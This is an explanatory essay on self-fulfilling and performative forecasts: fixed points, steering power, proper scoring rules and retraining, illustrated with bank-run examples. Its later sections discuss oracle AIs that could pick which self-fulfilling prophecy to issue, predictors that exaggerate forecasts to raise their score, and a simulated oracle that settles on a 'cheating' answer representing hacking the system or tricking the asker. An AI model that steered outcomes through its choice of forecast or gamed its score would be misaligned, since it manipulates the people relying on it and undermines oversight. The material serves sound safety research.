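# Choosing Among Several Self-Fulfilling Forecasts as a Source of Steering Power

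## How can several different forecasts all come true?

A forecast is self-fulfilling when it is still correct after people have read it and acted on it. Sociologists, economists and, more recently, computer scientists have studied such forecasts for about a century, mostly to find out whether anyone can publicly predict social events. A less familiar problem arises when two or more quite different forecasts of the same event would each come true if published. The forecaster, whether a person or a machine, then can't use accuracy to choose between them, and the choice determines what happens.

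The standard example is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagined a flourishing bank in 1932 with a large part of its assets in liquid form. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank really is insolvent. Merton argued that the belief had become part of the situation it described, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on the comet.

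In a footnote, Merton also noted the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because it changes people's behaviour. In a modern example, a navigation service predicts a clear road, and drivers switch to that road and fill it.

Merton's definition requires a self-fulfilling prophecy to begin as a false belief. The bank in his example would have survived for years without the rumour. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2009) also requires that at least some of the people involved fail to see how their own belief produced the result. The problem of choosing among forecasts can arise without either condition. A depositor who understands bank runs and knows that the forecast is causing the queue still has good reason to join it.

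### When a correct public forecast exists

A run either happens or does not, so a useful forecast of it is a probability. If a newspaper announces a probability p, then f(p) is the true probability of a run once depositors have read the announcement, and f is called the reaction function. A forecast is self-fulfilling, in the exact sense, when f(p) = p, and such a value of p is called a fixed point. A forecast is self-defeating when the reaction to it makes the announced number wrong. A forecast that influences its own outcome in either direction is called "performative".

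For a long time it was unclear whether forecasters could rely on a fixed point existing. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in a 1928 thesis that they could not. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, summarise his argument that an economic forecast with enough authority causes economic activity, which changes the quantities being forecast and so makes the forecast invalid. The philosopher Karl Popper later called this feedback the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that set its own fulfilment in motion. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, counts both Popper and Morgenstern as sceptics.

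Two papers from 1954 gave conditions under which a public prediction can change the course of events and still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with market prices and separated public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election polls, where voters may flock to the leader or rally to the underdog. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, to show that such a prediction exists if the predicted quantity stays within bounds and the reaction function is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps.

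For a single probability, the argument can be made with a graph that plots the announced probability horizontally and the resulting true probability vertically, both from 0 to 1. The two probabilities are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction function starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, because no probability is less than 0. It ends on the right edge, at or below the diagonal, because no probability exceeds 1. If the function is continuous, it must therefore touch the diagonal at least once, and the announced probability comes true wherever it does.

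This result also covers self-defeating forecasts. If a forecast of "no jam" fills the road and a forecast of "certain jam" empties it, some probability in between will keep away just enough drivers to be correct. Looking back on the result in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) wrote that in most cases of self-defeating prediction at least one correct forecast exists, at least conceptually.

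The theorem may be of limited use to a working forecaster. It assumes that the true probability changes continuously with the announced one, which may not hold. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the announced chance of a jam is 50% or more, so that the true chance drops to 10%, and crowd onto it whenever the announced chance is lower, so that the true chance rises to 90%. Then no announcement comes true. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics, including Henshel (1995), who consider smooth reactions sociologically implausible and conclude that the theorem rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found another problem. In a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of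 data.

The continuity objection is weaker if the forecaster may randomise. In the road example, announcing 49% on half the days and 51% on the other half gives jams on about half of all days, which matches the average forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves a far more general result for outcomes in a bounded range. A forecaster who learns from past outcomes and may randomise can always efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, across many classes of cases fixed beforehand, however sharply the reaction jumps as the forecast changes.

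Grunberg and Modigliani proved in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist, but they did not show how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster in their model has to know every equation that links the forecast to the outcome, including how far people believe the forecast. A correct forecast might therefore exist without the forecaster ever learning what it is.

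### Why there can be more than one

The pencil argument doesn't rule out the line touching the diagonal several times. Whether this is possible depends on how steep the reaction is. The slope of f is how many points the true probability rises when the announced probability rises by one point.

Suppose that forecasts of 10% and 90% are both self-fulfilling. As the announced probability rises from 10% to 90%, the true probability also rises by 80 points, so the average slope of the reaction over that range is exactly 1. If the slope were below 1 everywhere, the true probability would rise by fewer than 80 points, and 90% would not be self-fulfilling. A reaction with slope below 1 everywhere therefore allows at most one self-fulfilling forecast. If there are several, the slope must exceed 1 somewhere between them, unless every forecast between them is also self-fulfilling. Where the slope exceeds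 1, readers amplify the forecast, so one extra point of announced danger creates more than one point of real danger.

Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Drivers choosing a road are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. A population of only hermits has a falling reaction function, which crosses the diagonal once, so only one forecast can come true. With trackers the function rises, and it may rise steeply enough to cross the diagonal several times. Palacio-Vera also finds that when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not. The forecaster doesn't need to know what would have happened without the announcement, because the announcement itself gives depositors something to coordinate on.

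### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with exact numbers. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers take the figure into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

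f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product at the end is zero only when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. At those three values f(p) = p, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. Any other forecast misses by the amounts below.

| Announced probability of a run | True probability once depositors have read it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | +8.1 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 |
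| 30% | 24.6% | −5.4 |
| 50% | 47.6% | −2.4 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 75% | 77.2% | +2.2 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −5.4 |

The three fixed points differ in stability. Suppose the newspaper announces a figure slightly off a fixed point, observes the true probability, announces that instead, and keeps repeating this. Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by roughly the slope there. The fixed point is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1, because the distance shrinks, and unstable if the slope is above 1, because the distance grows.

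At each fixed point, only one term of the product's derivative is nonzero. The slope is therefore 1 − 1.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4 at 10%, 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = 1.225 at 60%, and 1 − 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64 at 90%. So 10% and 90% are stable and 60% is unstable. A newspaper that starts at 55% and keeps correcting its forecast publishes 53.8%, then 52.3%, then 50.5%, and ends up near 10%. One that starts at 65% publishes 66.0%, then 67.2%, then 68.7%, and ends up near 90%.

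A precarious value between two robust ones is common where people follow each other. *Geometric vulnerability of democratic institutions against lobbying* (2017) applies the same slope test to a model of elections in tiers, where each level's vote depends on the level below. The model has fixed points at 0%, 50% and 100% support. The middle one is unstable, so a small majority at the bottom grows into certainty at the top if there are enough tiers. Heitzig's example is a startup whose investors read a forecast of its success. The self-fulfilling values are 10%, 80% and 90%, and the 80% is precarious.

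An unstable forecast need not be inaccurate when it is announced only once. If the newspaper means to publish 60% but prints 61%, the true probability becomes 61.2%, so the forecast is off by 0.2 points. If it means to publish the stable value of 10% but prints 11%, the true probability becomes 10.4%, and the forecast is off by 0.6 points. Instability is a problem for the 60% forecast only when someone revises it in light of its own effects, which newspapers and prediction systems do all the time.

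### Steering power

A forecaster's steering power is the spread of outcomes it can bring about with accurate forecasts. In the bank example, the two stable forecasts are 10% and 90%, so the steering power is 80 percentage points. Including the unstable 60% forecast would not widen the spread. If a hundred banks were like this, a forecaster who always announced 10% would see about ten runs, and one who always announced 90% would see about ninety. Both would be accurate, though a formula that pays forecasters for accuracy might still pay one of them more.

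Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts is different from lying. A newspaper that wants to frighten depositors could announce 30% while knowing that the true figure will be 24.6%. Over enough similar cases, people could detect the lie by comparing its forecasts with what happened. The forecaster who picks 90% over 10% says nothing false, and people can't tell from the same comparison that it had a choice. They would have to know the reaction function, or at least what would have happened after a different announcement.

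Steering power also differs from influence. Consider a bank with the reaction function f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and a baseline of 20%, the probability of a run if nobody reads any forecast. The slope is 0.5 everywhere, and the only self-fulfilling forecast is 40%. Publishing that forecast has a large influence, because it doubles the probability of a run. But an accurate forecaster has no other forecast to choose, so its steering power is zero, although it could still publish nothing. Heitzig makes the same distinction. He argues that people consult a forecaster in order to be moved by the answer, so the concern should be the forecaster's discretion, not its influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "steering" differently, for any case in which a predictor becomes more accurate by changing the world it predicts, whether or not several forecasts would have been correct.

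The 80-point spread in the bank example understates the forecaster's freedom in one way and overstates it in another. It understates it by counting only forecasts that are exactly accurate. Between 10% and 90%, the announced and true probabilities never differ by more than 5.4 points. If readers tolerate errors of that size, which they could hardly detect for a rare event, the forecaster is no longer restricted to three values. It can announce any figure in that range and the true probability will be close to it.

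The second is that the extra fixed points are easily lost. The slope of f never rises above about 1.25, so readers amplify the forecast only slightly. Suppose some depositors ignore newspapers, so that the true probability of a run is a weighted average of f(p) and a 10% baseline, the chance of a run without any forecast. With 2% of the weight on the baseline, the upper two fixed points move towards each other, to roughly 66% and 84%. Once the weight passes about 3.3%, they disappear, and 10% is the only forecast that comes true. In this example, the forecaster has its 80 points of influence only while almost everyone believes the forecast.

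That result comes from one illustrative curve, which Oesterheld and colleagues did not estimate from any real bank. Merton's depositors respond to the queue as well as to the rumour, so their reaction is presumably much steeper. With a steeper reaction, several forecasts could remain self-fulfilling even if more people disbelieved the forecaster. Still, the curve suggests that steering power depends heavily on credibility, so a widely trusted forecaster deserves the most attention.

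### The worry about AI

In AI safety, the problem came up in discussions of oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Some researchers hoped these systems would be safe because they take no other action. In 2012, a commenter in an online discussion objected that a powerful oracle could model the effect of each answer it might give, and that if it aimed only to be correct, it would produce self-fulfilling prophecies without regard for human values. Others doubted this, arguing that an ordinary predictor does not evaluate the consequences of its own answers. Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on oracle designs for years, returned to self-confirming predictions in posts in 2019.

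*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a financial example in which developers train a model on market data and news, ask it to predict a stock's price a year ahead, and trade on the answer. If the model takes this use into account, it could settle on a fixed point in which it predicts a fall, the prediction sets off a sell-off, and the price falls. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues raise this problem in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) for their own proposal, the Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. They write that when several predictions would each be correct once made, even a purely predictive AI could end up "effectively getting to freely choose which of these self-fulfilling prophecies to provide".

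*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives two reasons why people might go along with a bad prophecy. First, if people act only on predictions that look good to them, the predictor has an incentive to find futures that look good but may not be. Second, a prediction that looks bad may come true anyway if acting on it is sensible for each person individually. In the bank run, for example, every depositor may prefer the world in which the newspaper printed 10%, but a depositor who reads 90% does best to go and queue.

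## Does accuracy favour one self-fulfilling forecast over another?

In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are equally accurate. But people who pay forecasters or train machines to forecast score each forecast against its outcome, and the usual scoring formulas do not treat the three alike.

### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The quadratic score is a common strictly proper rule. If a forecaster announces probability p for an event, it gives 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it does not. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 1, one who is certain and wrong scores −1, and one who announces 50% scores 0.5 either way.

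Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Announcing 70% earns 0.58 on average. Announcing 100% earns only 0.40, because of the days when it stays dry, and hedging at 50% earns 0.50. In general, if the true probability is q, the expected score is

1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The first penalty depends on the gap between the announced probability and the true probability, q. The second depends only on how unpredictable the event is, so it is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when q is 50%. Rain does not respond to forecasts, so the forecaster can remove the first penalty by announcing q but cannot change the second.

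Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, make the same split for the Brier score, a rescaled quadratic score. They note that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecaster cannot influence the event, an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956. If readers react to the forecast, q becomes f(p), and the forecaster controls both penalties. A small error may then be worth making if it makes the event more predictable.

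### Scoring the bank run

The scores below come from applying the quadratic formula to Oesterheld and colleagues' reaction function for the bank. The paper does not report them.

| Announced probability of a run | True probability once read | Penalty for error | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.013 | 0.149 | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.005 | 0.151 | 0.844 |
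| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.006 | 0.102 | 0.892 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% tie at 0.82, because a run with a 10% chance is exactly as predictable as a run with a 90% chance. The 60% forecast is just as accurate but scores only 0.52, because the outcome is less predictable. The newspaper scores highest, at 0.892, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely. The 5.4-point error lowers the score by 0.006, but the gain in predictability raises it by about thirteen times as much. The best calm forecast, near 3%, scores about 0.844.

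Whether the newspaper scores higher by predicting a run or predicting calm depends on where the depositors' behaviour puts the unstable fixed point. Here it is at 60%, closer to 90% than to 10%. If it were at 40% and the other two fixed points stayed where they are, the results would be mirrored. The newspaper would score highest by announcing no run at all, with 0.892 against 0.838 for announcing a certain run. The tie at 0.82 also depends on the exact numbers. If the upper self-fulfilling forecast were 91% instead of 90%, it would score 0.836 and beat the 10% forecast.

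The choice of scoring rule affects how far the newspaper exaggerates. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and developers train large language models with the same formula, its sign reversed. A forecaster who announces certainty and is wrong scores minus infinity, so the newspaper would stop short of 100%. It would still score best by announcing about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely.

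A payer can also break the tie deliberately. Suppose the payer adds a bonus of 0.01 to the quadratic score whenever a run happens. The rule stays strictly proper because a forecaster who cannot influence runs cannot influence the bonus. But the bonus is worth 0.009 on average to a newspaper that announces 90% and 0.001 to one that announces 10%, so the 90% forecast now has the higher expected score. A bonus for calm has the opposite effect, so two payers could both truthfully describe their rules as strictly proper while rewarding opposite outcomes.

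### Why the middle forecast always loses

The 60% forecast would score less than at least one of the other two under any strictly proper rule, not only the quadratic one. Under such a rule, the expected score of an accurate forecast, plotted against the probability, is a curve that bends upwards. Since 60% is a weighted average of 10% and 90%, with weights of 0.375 and 0.625, its score is less than the same weighted average of the scores at 10% and 90%, and so less than the higher of the two.

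In an appendix, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, if a self-fulfilling forecast is a mixture of other self-fulfilling forecasts, at least one of the others scores higher. For an event that either happens or does not, the self-fulfilling forecast with the best score is therefore always the lowest or the highest one, at one end of the forecaster's steering range.

So no strictly proper rule can make the newspaper indifferent among all three forecasts. A payer who wanted a neutral rule could at best make the two outer forecasts tie, perhaps with a bonus of the right size. That would require knowing where the outer forecasts lie, and the payer usually doesn't know this.

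### When only one forecast is accurate

The problem remains even when only one forecast is self-fulfilling. In the earlier bank example, with the reaction function f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, 40% is the only accurate forecast, so the forecaster has no steering power. Under the quadratic score, announcing 40% earns 0.52, while announcing 0% makes a run 20% likely and earns 0.60. A newspaper that maximised its score would therefore announce 0% and be wrong by 20 percentage points.

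Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule can fail in this way, wherever the unique fixed point lies between 0 and 1. Their proof starts with readers who make every forecast come true. Some other forecast then scores higher than the chosen fixed point, because the score curve is bowl-shaped. The proof next shifts the readers' response very slightly towards the chosen fixed point, so that only that forecast comes exactly true. This hardly changes the other forecast's score, which remains higher.

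They also show that such cases are the norm. Slightly exaggerating a self-fulfilling forecast adds almost no error penalty, because that penalty grows with the square of the error, while the gain in predictability grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration. If the newspaper moves from 90% to 91%, the true probability becomes 90.6%. The error adds about 0.00003 to the penalty, and the penalty for unpredictability falls by about 0.010. Exaggeration stops helping only if the reaction is exactly flat at that point, or if the forecast is exactly where the unpredictability penalty is highest, which is 50% for the quadratic score. For reaction functions drawn at random from a smooth family, the probability of either coincidence is zero, so the best forecast is almost surely not self-fulfilling unless it rules some outcome out.

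How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. For the quadratic score, the error is at most the steepest slope of the reaction function multiplied by the distance between the announcement and 50%. A slope of 0.5 allows an error of up to 25 points, and the newspaper that denied the risk was off by 20. For the logarithmic score, the limit at that slope is about 11 points. In simulations with straight-line reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues found cases that reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5. They also drew random reactions for events with five possible outcomes. In the 948 cases where the computation finished, the average error was about as large as overstating one outcome by 7 points and understating another by 7.

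These simulations are small, and the theory assumes the forecaster knows the reaction function exactly. A real newspaper would know it only roughly and might exaggerate less, or in the wrong direction.

A forecast with a small error can also have a large effect that is easy to miss. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a reaction function that starts at 2.4%, rises with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 80%, and then stays flat. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 80%, which scores 0.68 under the quadratic score. Announcing 0% makes the event 2.4% likely and scores 0.952. Readers would hardly notice an error of 2.4 points, yet the event's probability is nearly 78 points lower than the accurate forecast would have made it. The forecaster's steering power is still zero, because there is only one self-fulfilling forecast.

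### Can a better rule remove the distortion?

For events with two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast almost self-fulfilling. The limit on the forecast's error depends on the ratio of the score curve's slope to its curvature, and an exponential curve keeps this ratio small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use such a curve to keep the error below any chosen level, provided that the payer knows a maximum for the slope of the reaction function.

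However, such a rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. A payer might have to offer a human expert millions of dollars for forecasts near two-thirds and a few cents for forecasts near one-half. An AI system trained on the rule might predict badly where the stakes are low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that limits the error as tightly has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

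Even this rule ranks the self-fulfilling forecasts, because the score rises with the probability of whichever outcome the designer lists first. The newspaper scores best with a forecast near 90% if "run" is listed first, and near 10% if "no run" is. The rule nearly removes the exaggeration, but the order in which the designer lists the outcomes still determines whether a run is likely.

With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Suppose the newspaper gives separate probabilities for no run, a run that the bank survives, and a collapse. The expected score of an accurate forecast is a surface over the possible forecasts, with contour lines along which the score stays the same. For any rule, the proof constructs readers who respond to a move along a contour line by shifting the true probabilities to where the score is higher, so the forecaster gains by misreporting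 along that line. Even when readers react only weakly, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the slope of their reaction.

Boeken and colleagues prove more broadly that no scoring rule can make a correct forecast the best one however readers react, unless it gives the same score in every case. Their result holds even for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome under each possible circumstance. The proof needs a rule that gives a higher score to a slightly wrong forecast of an easily predicted event than to a correct forecast of a hard one, as the quadratic and logarithmic scores both do. They then suppose that a correct forecast leads readers into the hard case and a particular wrong forecast leads them into the easy one. In their example, jams on a highway are hard to predict. A forecaster announces a terrible jam there, drivers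 take a more predictable road, and nobody finds out whether the announcement was true.

The theorem implies that a payer who knows nothing about the reaction can't rely on a scoring formula alone for honest reports. It covers every possible reaction, including perverse ones, so it doesn't imply that forecasters will misreport in any particular market.

### Paying for accuracy and nothing else

One solution is to leave out the penalty for unpredictability, which causes the distortion. Boeken and colleagues propose that the payer estimate only the gap between the forecast and the true probability. For the Brier score, the payer collects several outcomes under the same forecast, squares the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, and subtracts the part expected from chance alone. Suppose a newspaper announces 90% for a hundred similar banks and 87 suffer runs. The squared gap is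 0.0009 and the chance part is about 0.0011, so the estimated error is no larger than zero. The method needs at least two outcomes from the same situation, which a single bank can't provide. When a correct forecast exists, the method makes correct forecasting the best policy.

The newspaper earns the same for forecasting 10%, 60% or 90%, because all three forecasts have zero error. It earns less for announcing that a run is certain. Rewarding accuracy alone therefore produces accurate forecasts but gives the newspaper no reason to prefer one of the three.

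*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses audits instead. In its model, an event has a true probability before anyone forecasts it, and the forecast then changes that probability. The forecast may move the probability part of the way towards itself, as when a forecast of inflation leads people to buy early. Or an extreme forecast may push the probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. Auditors fine the forecaster for misreporting the original probability, and the expected fine grows with the size of the misreport.

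Chan shows that even with such fines, a strictly proper rule does not make the original probability the best announcement, except in special cases such as 50%. Suppose the original probability is 90% and the announcement pulls the true probability a quarter of the way towards itself. Under the quadratic score, the best announcement is 100% without audits and 95% with an expected fine of 3 times the squared misreport. Larger fines bring the best announcement closer to 90%, but never exactly there.

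Chan proposes dropping the score and paying a flat fee, while keeping the fine. The forecaster can then lose money only by misreporting, so it does best by reporting honestly. Chan acknowledges that the auditors need some idea of the true probability, and that a wrong forecast may look as plausible as a right one. Chan also acknowledges that it is unclear how anyone could fine an algorithm, and that a flat fee gives the forecaster little reason to learn more about the event.

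In the bank example, whether accuracy favours one forecast depends on what the auditors compare it with. If they check whether the announced probability was correct after depositors had read it, then 10%, 60% and 90% all pass. If they use Chan's definition of honesty and compare the forecast with the probability of a run before any announcement, only one passes. The auditors' estimate of that probability then determines what the newspaper prints, so the discretion moves from the newspaper to the auditors.

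### Does evidence break the tie?

A forecaster could ignore scores and believe what the evidence supports. Philosophers have studied whether evidence can settle such cases, and Oesterheld and colleagues link their problem to a 2013 paper by Hilary Greaves. In one of her cases, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed, whatever that is. The reaction function is the diagonal, so every forecast is self-fulfilling. Facts about the chasm or his legs can't favour 90% over 20%, because his confidence fixes the chance.

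If Bob is certain that he will succeed, he will, and if he is certain that he will fail, he will. Either belief is perfectly accurate, whereas if he is 50% confident, he has an even chance of succeeding and can't predict the outcome. Accuracy therefore favours both certain forecasts over the 50% one but doesn't favour either of them over the other, much as with the bank. Most people would advise Bob to be certain of success, but they would do so because they want him to reach the other side, not because that belief would be more accurate.

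Another of Greaves's cases raises a serious objection to giving accuracy even this much authority. Emily can see a child standing in front of her, and ten more children are in a summerhouse. If she is certain that the child in front of her is there, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 50%. If she is certain that the child is not there, all ten will come out. Under squared error, denying the visible child adds 1 point of error, but she can then predict the other ten perfectly. If she believes her eyes, her total error is 2.5 points on average, all from the other ten. She therefore maximises accuracy by denying what she can see, which few people would call rational. So a belief's effect on its own accuracy may not be the kind of reason that should decide what to believe. But if Bob ignores that effect, he loses his only reason to avoid the middle, and the newspaper loses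 its reason to avoid 60%.

The appendix by Oesterheld and colleagues connects this dispute to forecasting. A forecaster who counts the effect of each announcement on the outcome chooses the forecast that maximises the score. One who treats the outcome as given while choosing the announcement can settle on any self-fulfilling forecast, but on no other kind.

J. David Velleman accepted this freedom in "Epistemic Freedom" (1989), defining it as the "freedom to affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong" (quoted in Fernandes 2016, *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*). In his example, a doctor predicts where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse acts on the prediction. The doctor may have conclusive evidence that the patient will go to one ward, because he knows what he is about to say. But part of that evidence shows that he would also be right if he named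 a different ward. Velleman concludes that the doctor may predict whichever ward he likes, within reason, whatever the evidence as a whole supports.

Fernandes replies that such a belief is justified, if at all, only after the person has formed it, because the evidence for it depends on the person already holding it. On her view, nobody is justified in forming it without regard to evidence. She also argues that Velleman's account relies on an unexplained ability to believe things at will.

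The point about believing at will matters less for a newspaper, which can print 90% without first believing it. The point about justification still applies, because before printing, the newspaper has no more evidence for 90% than for 10%, and afterwards it has excellent evidence for whichever it printed. So even if Fernandes is right against Velleman, evidence still doesn't favour one forecast over the other.

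A newspaper's past forecasts are evidence about what it will print next. If it has printed 10% for a hundred similar banks, it can reasonably expect to print 10% again, and so expect no run. But this gives it no reason to think that a forecast of 90% would have been wrong.

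## Which forecast does a trained predictor end up giving?

A trained system has to output a forecast even if neither accuracy nor evidence gives a reason to choose between 10% and 90%. Often nobody chooses the value on purpose, and it results from training decisions that the developers made for other reasons, such as which years of records to use.

### Retraining on what happened

When data change over time, developers usually retrain by fitting a model to the latest records, using it, collecting the new outcomes and fitting it again. For the bank run, this is the repeated correction described earlier, which moves away from the unstable forecast of 60%. A newspaper that first forecasts 55% reaches 45% after five rounds, 22% after ten and 10.4% after fifteen. One that first forecasts 65% reaches 72%, 83% and 89% after the same numbers of rounds.

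The starting value comes from the records used for training. If the developers first train on quiet years, in which 20% of similar banks suffered runs, the forecasts settle at 10%. If they train on a crisis in which 65% did, the forecasts settle at 90%. The developers therefore choose the outcome when they choose the years, probably without knowing it. Near the dividing line, luck matters too. Suppose the newspaper announces a 62% chance of a run for each of a hundred such banks, which makes the true probability 62.4%. There is a little over a one-in-four chance that fewer than 60 of them will suffer runs, and the next forecast then starts on the other side of the line.

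Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, set out the standard theory of retraining. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that result from using the stable model. Retraining such a model on those data returns the same model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a probability forecast scored by a strictly proper rule is performatively stable exactly when it is self-fulfilling. The 60% forecast is therefore performatively stable, even though it is an unstable fixed point. Retraining on data that followed it gives 60% again.

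The 2020 paper proves that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the loss function, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the theorem as an algorithmic counterpart of the 1954 existence proofs, since it shows that a stable model exists and also gives a procedure for finding it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit, so in practice developers stop once the updates become small.

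For a single probability and squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition requires the slope of the reaction function to stay between −1 and 1. There can then be only one self-fulfilling forecast, so the theorem applies only when there is no choice between forecasts. In the bank example, the slope reaches about 1.25 and the theorem doesn't apply, but retraining still settles on one of two forecasts. In other cases, retraining may never settle. In the road example, where drivers crowd in whenever the announced chance of a jam is below 50%, it alternates between 10% and 90% forever.

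The paper also has an experiment that starts from a real data set but uses a model of how people respond to the predictor, so it can't show which forecast a system would end up giving after retraining if real depositors read its forecasts.

### Leaving the forecast's own effect out of the learning signal

Retraining ends at accurate forecasts rather than exaggerated ones because each update treats the latest outcomes as fixed. Gradient descent, which adjusts a forecast in small steps to improve its score, also ends at accurate forecasts if it ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome.

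The quadratic score shows why. If the procedure holds the true probability q fixed, the slope of the expected score is 4(q − p). This is zero only when the announced p equals q, so a self-fulfilling forecast leaves nothing to correct. If the procedure also counts the effect of the announcement on depositors, the slope becomes

4(f(p) − p) + 2f′(p)(2p − 1),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. At 90% the first term is zero and the second is about 1.02, so the procedure keeps raising the forecast towards 100%.

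Including this second term can reverse the outcome. At 55%, the first term is about −0.05, so a procedure that ignores its influence lowers the forecast and ends at 10%. A procedure that accounts for its influence adds the second term, about 0.25, so it raises the forecast and ends up forecasting a run with certainty. Its dividing line is near 52%, not 60%.

Ordinary training on recorded outcomes leaves the second term out, because the developers have no formula for how depositors react. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that this may make the system safer, because its forecasts are honest and accidents such as the starting value, not a goal, determine which self-fulfilling forecast it gives. But anyone who knows roughly where the dividing line lies can choose the starting value deliberately, and the resulting forecasts will look just as honest.

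People's reactions to forecasts often jump at a threshold. School counsellors, for instance, may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of success falls below a cutoff. Perdomo's 2025 method handles such jumps by running a learning algorithm for n rounds, keeping the predictor from each round, and using one of them at random for each new case. The average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is the best possible rate even when forecasts don't influence outcomes.

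Perdomo guarantees accuracy, but forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally accurate, so the algorithm's internal workings determine which one it gives. One algorithm he uses adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those made on similar cases with similar forecasts, and then repeatedly halves the range of forecasts to find one at which the sum is zero. Suppose the newspaper already has a record of errors for forecasts from 0% to 100%. At 50%, runs were slightly rarer than announced, so the search discards the upper half and ends near 10%. If the unstable forecast were 40% instead of 60%, runs at 50% would have been slightly more common than announced, and the same search would end near 90%.

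Perdomo also shows that forecasts can be accurate on average and still have the worst possible squared error. In his example, the true probability is 1 point above any announcement up to 50% and 1 point below any higher one. Mixing 50% with a figure just above it matches outcomes on average, but the expected squared error is about 0.25 because the event then happens about half the time. Announcing 0% or 100% would have an error of only 0.01. He concludes that algorithms of this kind naturally lead to performative stability rather than the best score.

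### Searching over the possible answers

A system could instead consider many answers, estimate what would follow from each, and give the one with the best score. Stuart Armstrong simulated this kind of oracle alongside simpler ones in a 2019 post. Each oracle announces a number between −5 and 5. The outcome is then a random number whose average and spread depend on the announcement, and the loss is the squared difference between the announcement and the outcome.

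Two announcements, −2 and 4, are self-fulfilling on average. At −2 the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, so the expected loss is 1. At 4 the standard deviation is 4, so the expected loss is 16. At −2.5 the outcome is always −3, so the announcement is off by 0.5 but the loss is only 0.25. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss is zero, to represent cheating, such as hacking the system or tricking the person who asked.

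| Oracle | How it chooses | Where it ends | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded | Announces the average of past outcomes, ignoring its influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | Tries 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Tries 101 values, 0.1 apart, and keeps the best | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Predicts the outcome for rounds in which its answer is hidden | 1 | 0, apart from random variation |

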